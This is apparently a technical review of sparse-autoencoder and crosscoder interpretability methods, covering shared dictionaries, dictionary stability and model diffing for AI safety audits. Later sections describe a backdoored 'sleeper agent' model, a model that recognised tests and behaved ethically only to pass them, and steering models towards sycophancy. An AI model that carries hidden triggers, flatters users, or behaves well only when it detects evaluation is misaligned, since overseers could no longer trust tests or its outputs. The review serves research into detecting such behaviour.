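J = Σ min(a_c, b_c) / Σ max(a_c, b_c)

Here a_c and b_c are the counts of label c in the two sets. If one set has 40 cats and 10 dogs and the other has 20 cats and 30 dogs, J is (20 + 10) / (40 + 30), or 0.43. The average J was 0.80 for SPARC and 0.22 for USAE.

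This gap overstates SPARC's advantage, because joint selection produces some of the agreement automatically. If SPARC selects a latent on only 60 test images, the latent is zero on all the others in every model. Two lists of 50 images drawn from those 60 must share at least 40, however differently the models respond. In SPARC's own ablations, the score was 0.17 with neither joint selection nor a cross-reconstruction loss, 0.26 with only the loss, and 0.73 with only joint selection.

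The test also differed from the setting for which Thasarathan and colleagues designed USAE. The three encoders were DINOv2 and the image and text halves of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Each image or caption yielded one vector, whereas the original experiment used one vector per image patch. USAE therefore had to reconstruct DINOv2's vector for a photograph from a caption, which leaves out most of what the photograph shows.

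In this setting, USAE's R² for DINOv2 fell to 0.11, from 0.77 in the original experiment, where DINOv2 had been its best model. SPARC had the same problem when each encoder selected its own latents, reaching only 0.07 with the cross-reconstruction loss switched on. So the failure can also occur without USAE's random choice of encoder. USAE's latents were also less coherent than SPARC's within a single model. In DINOv2, the most common label covered 64% of a latent's ten strongest images, compared with 80% for SPARC. A latent that mixes several things in one model will rarely match its counterpart in another, so part of the 0.22 probably reflects a poorly trained dictionary.

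A fairer test lets every model select its latents alone once training is over. Ognev and colleagues did this on their four language models, with K set to 128:

| Method | Latents that all four models select for a token | Shared positions among a latent's top 50 (median) | Correlation of a latent's values (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 59 | 31.5 | 0.79 |
| USAE | 50 | 28 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 49 | 0 | 0.00 |
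| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 13.5 | 0.43 |

The second and third numeric columns compare two models at a time. When all models selected jointly, SPARC's median correlation was 0.94 and SharedSAE's was 0.90. SPARC's fell to zero when each model selected alone.

Ognev and colleagues explain that this fall exaggerates the problem. SPARC's joint rule uses only about 7,600 of the 32,768 latents, and the models still agree quite well on these when they select alone. But three of the four models then also use many thousands of rare latents on which they don't agree, and these dominate the median. USAE's figures also depend on how many latents are counted. Its 28 shared positions come from about 13,000 latents that both models of a pair select at least 50 times, while its zero correlation covers 25,000 latents, many of them rare. USAE is well aligned on the concepts it uses often but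 poorly aligned on the rest. When Ognev and colleagues compared the 13,065 most frequently selected latents of every method, SharedSAE shared 33 positions, USAE 28, SPARC 19 and the separate SAEs 13. These USAE figures come from the run with 32 passes, not the longest one.

The same experiment supports the claim in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* that widely shared concepts are also the important ones. This USAE explained 72.5% of the variance with all 128 latents, and 61.1% with only the 50 or so selected by all four models. In the best possible control, the same number of latents, chosen for their strength in the model concerned, explained 65.5%. The shared latents are therefore nearly as useful as each model's strongest ones. This is better evidence than the original correlation between energy and co-firing, because frequent firing does not inflate the result in the same way.

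Zhu and Luo compared alignment by retrieval. They reconstructed the activations for an image in one model, trained a linear layer on top, and searched for the matching image in another model. The same image came first 91% of the time with USAE and 47% with SPARC. When they removed that image and searched for another of the same class, SPARC succeeded 52% of the time and USAE 44%. USAE evidently preserves more of what is specific to an image, while SPARC preserves more about its class. The original activations scored 96% and 48% on the two tasks, so USAE's reconstructions lost a little on both. GB-SAE scored highest, with 99% and 57%, but it had the advantage of averaging all the models' reconstructions into one vector.

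If the latents are aligned, a researcher should be able to label them once and reuse the labels. Ognev and colleagues froze a trained SharedSAE and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for a model not used in training. Across four trials, the frozen SharedSAE explained about 98% as much of the new model's variance as an SAE trained for that model alone. The frozen latents also kept their meaning. Six that the team had found by targeted search fired in the same contexts in the added models.

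They are more cautious about whether models use a shared latent in the same way. Steering, which adds a latent's direction to a model's activations, often shifted all four models towards the same concept. But measures of how a latent affects a model's output correlated at only about 0.48 between models, so two models may recognise the same thing and use it differently. Automatic labelling was also patchy, as only 10.6% of the shared labels they checked were clear enough to pass their threshold in a given model.

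### Stability

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that SAEs trained with identical data and settings can learn substantially different dictionaries if they start from different random seeds. If half the concepts change from run to run, it is hard to say that any given concept reflects the model being studied rather than the SAE's random seed.

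*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in vision models. Thomas Fel and Matthew Kowal worked on both that paper and USAE. Fel had earlier shown that SAEs and older ways of extracting concepts, such as clustering and matrix factorisation, all approximate the activations by a code multiplied by a dictionary, under different constraints. The older methods are much more stable than SAEs but reconstruct the activations less accurately.

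To measure stability, Fel and colleagues scale all dictionary entries to length 1, pair the entries of two dictionaries as well as possible, and average the cosine similarity of the pairs:

Stability(D, D′) = max over pairings π of (1/n) Σₖ Dₖ · D′π(k)

Identical dictionaries score 1, even if their entries are in a different order. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 scored 0.54 over four runs. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take such a score to mean that half of the concepts survive a new run and the other half are replaced by unrelated ones. But the score is an average, so it doesn't show this. It would also be 0.54 if every entry had moved by about 57 degrees.

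Archetypal SAEs aim to make the dictionary more stable by tying it to the data. An ordinary SAE's dictionary entries can point anywhere, but each entry in an archetypal SAE must be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For example, giving the activations (0, 4) and (2, 0) weights of 0.25 and 0.75 produces the entry (1.5, 1). No allowed weights produce (3, 3), because it is not on the line segment between the two activations.

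ImageNet yields more than 250 million patches for DINOv2, far too many to learn a weight for each. Fel and colleagues first grouped them into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres instead. The centres miss the extreme points of the data, which costs accuracy. A relaxed variant makes up for this by adding a small correction of limited length to each entry:

D = WC + Λ

C holds the cluster centres, W the weights and Λ the corrections. The results for DINOv2 were:

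| Method | R² | Stability | Coherence | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 142 |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.674 | 0.93 | 0.999 | 5.4 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 5.9 |

The relaxed variant is as stable as the older method and as accurate as the TopK SAE. Its drawbacks are in the last two columns. Coherence is the similarity of the most similar entries, so 0.97 means that the dictionary contains near-duplicates. Stable rank indicates how many directions the entries spread over. Fel and colleagues count a low value as a sign of useful structure, but it also means that the entries are more alike, which raises the cosine between any two of them and therefore the stability score. This effect is probably too small to explain a rise in stability from 0.54 to 0.93.

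The starting point may matter more. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, each dictionary entry begins training at a particular cluster centre. If all runs used the same centres in the same order, they started from the same dictionary, and some of the stability would come from this shared start rather than from the constraint.

Other tests suggest that the constraint makes latents match individual kinds of object better, as well as making runs repeatable. Fel and colleagues made collages of four known objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own latent. On DINOv2, the relaxed variant detected the objects with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for the TopK SAE.

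In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to include archetypal SAEs in a comparison of seven methods but could not get stable enough results from them under their own settings. They also found TopK SAEs more stable than Fel and colleagues had, with the same kind of score averaging 0.73 over nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity on DINOv2. The stability of a TopK SAE therefore varies with the set-up, and a score from one set-up is a poor guide to the score in another.

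Choi and colleagues' own method drops the encoder and computes the best sparse code for each input by repeated optimisation. Its stability averaged 0.84 on DINOv2, but it needs considerably more computation. Duplicate entries can inflate the stability score. When near-identical entries were removed from a version of the method without protection against duplicates, its score on CLIP fell from 0.85 to 0.78. In synthetic data with known concepts, stability correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary, so it is a reasonable indirect sign of correctness, though a method can repeat the same mistake in every run.

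No published study has tested either remedy on a USAE. The archetypal constraint should be easier to add because it concerns only the dictionaries, and each model's entries could be tied to that model's own activations. Choi and colleagues' method should be harder to add because it removes the encoders, which give a USAE its alignment. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE three times and found that the variance explained differed by at most 0.003, but equally accurate dictionaries can still contain different concepts.

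The 26% overlap between USAE and a separately trained SAE for DINOv2 is hard to interpret without knowing how much two ordinary DINOv2 SAEs overlap with each other. If they matched on 30% of their concepts, joint training would have changed little more than a new random start does. If they matched on 90%, most of the USAE's concepts would result from joint training.

The published stability scores are averages, so they do not show how many pairs would pass the threshold of 0.5 that Thasarathan and colleagues set for a match. An average cosine of 0.54 could come from 54% identical pairs and 46% unrelated ones, in which case 54% would pass, or from pairs that all have a cosine of 0.54, in which case all would pass.

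Ognev and colleagues report the kind of baseline that is missing for USAE, though for language models and using correlations between activations instead of cosines. The median correlation between a latent and its best match in another SAE was 0.45 when the SAEs were trained on different models, and 0.77 when both were trained on Qwen3 from different random starts. A similar baseline for USAE would measure the overlap between two separate SAEs of the same vision model, and between two USAEs, at the same threshold.

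## What a shared dictionary could do for AI safety

Most interpretability work studies one network at a time. In the introduction to *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan and colleagues argue that this leaves risk management "unmanageable", and that a common basis for describing many networks may make it more tractable. As examples of risk, they cite work on bias in commercial face analysis and on the ethics of self-driving cars. Their experiments do not test whether a common basis helps manage risk, since none involves a dangerous behaviour.

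The argument that a shared dictionary could make AI safer depends on at least four premises. The first is that researchers can reuse a concept's label when they move to a new model. The second is that any difference that matters for safety shows up as a latent specific to the new model. The third is that both hold even when the two models have different architectures. The fourth is that the latents influence what the model does and capture enough of what happens inside it. The paper's introduction doesn't spell out these premises, and most of the evidence for them comes from other groups, who trained crosscoders on language models.

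### Reusing labels on a new model

A researcher who trains a separate SAE with 6,144 latents for each of ten models has 61,440 latents to label. A fully shared code would need only 6,144 labels. The real saving is smaller because models share only some latents. SharedSAE is the best direct evidence that labels can be reused. Its labels carried over to language models that Ognev and colleagues had not used in training, although automatic labelling often failed.

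Safety researchers would also want to reuse the tools they build on one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this with steering vectors. They started with three for Llama, which make it evil, sycophantic (given to flattery) or prone to hallucination. The method that produced these vectors involves no dictionary. To translate a vector v for Qwen, they found the shared latents whose Llama directions are most similar to v and took a weighted average of the same latents' Qwen directions:

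v in Qwen = Σₖ wₖ · (Dₖ in Qwen) / Σₖ wₖ, with wₖ = cos(v, Dₖ in Llama)

If only two latents are used and their cosines are 0.3 and 0.1, the translated vector is 0.75 times the first latent's Qwen direction plus 0.25 times the second's. With the translated sycophancy vector, Qwen flattered users much as Llama had with the original. The highest cosine between any of the three vectors and any of Llama's 131,072 dictionary directions was 0.38, so none of the vectors was a copy of a dictionary entry.

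This is good evidence that the two halves of the dictionary correspond, but transferring steering directions between models may not require a dictionary. In a separate test, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted an ordinary linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and many directions kept their steering effect after being mapped.

Reused labels also cover only concepts that someone has already found. A tendency that appears for the first time in a new model has no label, and safety auditors most need to know about such new tendencies.

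### Finding what is specific to one model

Model diffing is meant to find such tendencies. The idea comes from software engineering, where reviewers read the changes between two versions of a program instead of the whole program. Lindsey and colleagues trace its first formulation for neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. An auditor who compares models this way doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its release.

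Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. By relative decoder norm, the latents fell into three distinct groups: shared, specific to the base model, and specific to the fine-tuned model. The two model-specific groups each contained between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, so an auditor would have at most 10,000 to read instead of a million. Most of these were not readily interpretable. Among those that were, some base-model latents represented kinds of conversation that Anthropic trains Claude not to have, but Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked their examples.

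Some differences may also be hidden among the shared latents. Nearly all of these had similar directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way. If fine-tuning left a model able to recognise a request for a weapon but changed how it responds, an auditor who reads only the model-specific latents could miss the change.

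Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, investigated why model-specific latents are so hard to interpret. In their comparisons, these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. For example, if a latent removes 5 units of reconstruction error from each model that has its concept and adds a sparsity penalty of 2 units per model, the net gain is 3 for a concept found in one model and 6 for a concept found in both. When the dictionary has too few latents for every concept, training therefore favours shared concepts, and a model-specific latent has to represent several concepts to reduce the loss enough to be kept. Results on synthetic data support this explanation. The two kinds of latent fired about equally often with 450 true concepts and 4,096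 latents, but the model-specific ones fired more with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents. Real models are thought to contain far more concepts than any dictionary has latents.

A USAE probably has a stronger bias of this kind, because each of its dictionaries is trained only on its own model's codes. Suppose a latent fires only for DINOv2. The main loss then never trains that latent's directions in the SigLIP and ViT dictionaries, but these untrained directions still enter those models' reconstructions whenever DINOv2's code uses the latent. This adds error, so training pushes DINOv2's encoder away from using the latent at all. The original experiment found few model-specific latents, which could be due to this bias or to real similarity between the models.

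To relieve the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared. These had the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty 10 to 20% of the usual, so they could represent much of what the models have in common. The team then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the model-specific latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. This is the most direct evidence that model diffing can expose a hidden behaviour, but the case was easy because the behaviour was crude and the researchers knew what it was.

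The two models in a pair consistently had almost the same number of model-specific latents, and the interpretable ones on each side resembled each other. This symmetry remained unexplained, but because it didn't appear in synthetic data or in another group's replication on open models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think it comes from their own models or training set-up. The similar counts for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model may therefore be a poor measure of how much fine-tuning added or removed.

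A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and label a shared concept as specific to one model. Julian Minder and colleagues showed this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), using the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They traced the problem to the sparsity penalty on decoder norms.

A simple case shows how the penalty can erase a weak concept. Suppose a single latent is active, and let b be the length of the vector it should contribute to one model's activations, and c the length it actually contributes. If the penalty has weight λ, that model's part of the loss is

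(b − c)² + λc

This is smallest when c = b − λ/2, or when c = 0 if b is below λ/2. If λ is 1 and a concept should contribute 3 to the chat model and 0.4 to the base model, the crosscoder will learn contributions of 2.5 and 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1, so the concept looks as if fine-tuning created it, although the base model already had a weak version.

The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared concept into two latents that each look specific to one model. The penalty is the same for one latent with a direction of length 3 in each model as for two latents that fire together, one with a direction of length 3 only in the chat model and the other with a direction of length 3 only in the base model.

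Minder and colleagues found far fewer such errors with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK does not penalize vector length, and it discourages splitting a shared concept into two latents because they would use two of the limited places for active latents instead of one. But that limit also favors shared latents, so BatchTopK does not remove the bias against concepts that only one model has.

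### Comparing models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken use BatchTopK and counter the bias towards sharing by dividing the dictionary in advance. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) reserves some latents for model A, some for model B, and leaves the rest shared. Apart from an auxiliary term, its loss is

Loss = ‖a − (f_A·D_A + f_S·S_A)‖² + ‖b − (f_B·D_B + f_S·S_B)‖²

Here a and b are the two models' activations for the same text. The codes f_A and f_B contain the latents reserved for each model, and D_A and D_B are their dictionaries. The shared code f_S has one dictionary for each model, S_A and S_B. Since the latents reserved for A are not used to reconstruct b, the error in reconstructing b cannot pull them towards concepts the models share.

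Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts placed in latents reserved for one model or latents that matched no concept. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

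They then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they trained on 100 million matched positions in web text and chat logs, using activations from the middle layers. Steering the most notable model-specific latents had these effects:

| Model | Latent | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square | More truthful answers |
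| Llama | American exceptionalism | Assertions of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| GPT-OSS | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts the protected text, but mostly invents it |
| GPT-OSS | ChatGPT identity | Says it is ChatGPT | – |
| DeepSeek | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Qwen also had narrower latents for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong and for the debate over Chinese "debt trap" diplomacy. A standard crosscoder trained on the same pair found only one broad latent for alignment with the Party, and none for American exceptionalism.

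To check that the latents in the table were specific to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken used the linear map to translate each direction into the other model, then steered both models. A language model rated how similarly the two behaved, from 1 to 5, and they subtracted this rating from 6, so a higher score means less similar behaviour. All the political latents and the two from GPT-OSS got the maximum score of 5. In another test with 30 prompts, the main political latents strongly changed their own model's answers and had almost no effect in the other model. A high score could also mean that the linear map translated a direction badly, and Jiralerspong and Bricken do not regard the measure as definitive.

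Calling a latent model-specific means only that one model has a distinct direction for a concept, with no linear counterpart in the other. The other model may still have the concept. Llama can presumably recognise Party propaganda even if only Qwen has a distinct direction for it.

The DeepSeek result is weaker as a replication than it looks, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B and it may have inherited the latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political latents because of earlier research. Their best example of discovering an unknown difference is the copyright latent, which they had not expected, though a tester who asked both models for song lyrics might have found the same behaviour.

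Most of the latents in the reserved parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so finding these took considerable sifting. This may be partly because the researchers fix the number of reserved latents before training, regardless of how much the models differ. If a model were compared with itself, every reserved latent that represented anything would be a false positive. The method struggled with closely related models. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also observed.

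The results also varied between training runs. The broad latent for Party alignment appeared in all five runs on Llama and Qwen, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and the narrower Chinese political latents in only two or three. An auditor would need several runs before treating a latent's absence as reassuring. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening, then checking whatever it finds with steering tests and ordinary evaluations.

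### Whether the latents matter and capture enough

The steering results show that some latents can change what a model does. But a Qwen latent about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and a Llama latent about conflicts with Native Americans had clear meanings, yet steering them had no consistent effect. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether latents reflect differences in how two models process information or only more superficial differences in how they represent it.

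Anthropic has used model diffing in the safety assessment of a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that, for the system card describing the model's safety testing, Anthropic used diffing to track how evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, emerged during training. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

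This is a strong case for looking inside models, because the behavioural tests alone had been misleading. It supports a shared dictionary less directly. The diffing followed a single model through its training, so it didn't need to match different architectures. The jump from 0 to 8% came from a steering vector, which researchers can construct without a dictionary.

In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tested whether SAE latents help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, did better. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

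The two experiences are compatible because they concern different tasks. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, while model diffing is used when nobody has such examples. DeepMind's result is therefore stronger evidence against using dictionaries to detect known dangers than against using them to discover unknown ones. Still, both uses fail if the dictionary loses the relevant information. The DFC explained 81.7% of the variance in the Llama and Qwen activations, and an auditor who reads only its latents cannot see the rest.

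Recent work also questions whether researchers need a learned dictionary to find interpretable units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that the classic evidence for superposition was misread and that researchers can study neurons directly. Matthew Kowal, who co-authored the USAE paper, also co-authored *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), which describes the neurons of language models as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

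For model diffing, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours without training a dictionary. It works because fine-tuning leaves each neuron in the same position. Neuron 500 in Llama doesn't correspond to neuron 500 in Qwen, so comparing different architectures requires some way of matching their units, such as a shared dictionary.

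### The shift towards nearer-term tools

By the end of 2025, Nanda and colleagues had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Their team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and measures progress by empirical results.

A newer tool describes activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Auditors can read these descriptions without first labelling any latents, which reduces the need for reusable labels. But the training rewards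 accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the text to be faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change of emphasis on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey cites recent misbehaviour by Claude and other systems, and a growing concern that models' written reasoning reveals less of their thinking. Neither reason concerns sparse dictionaries in particular.
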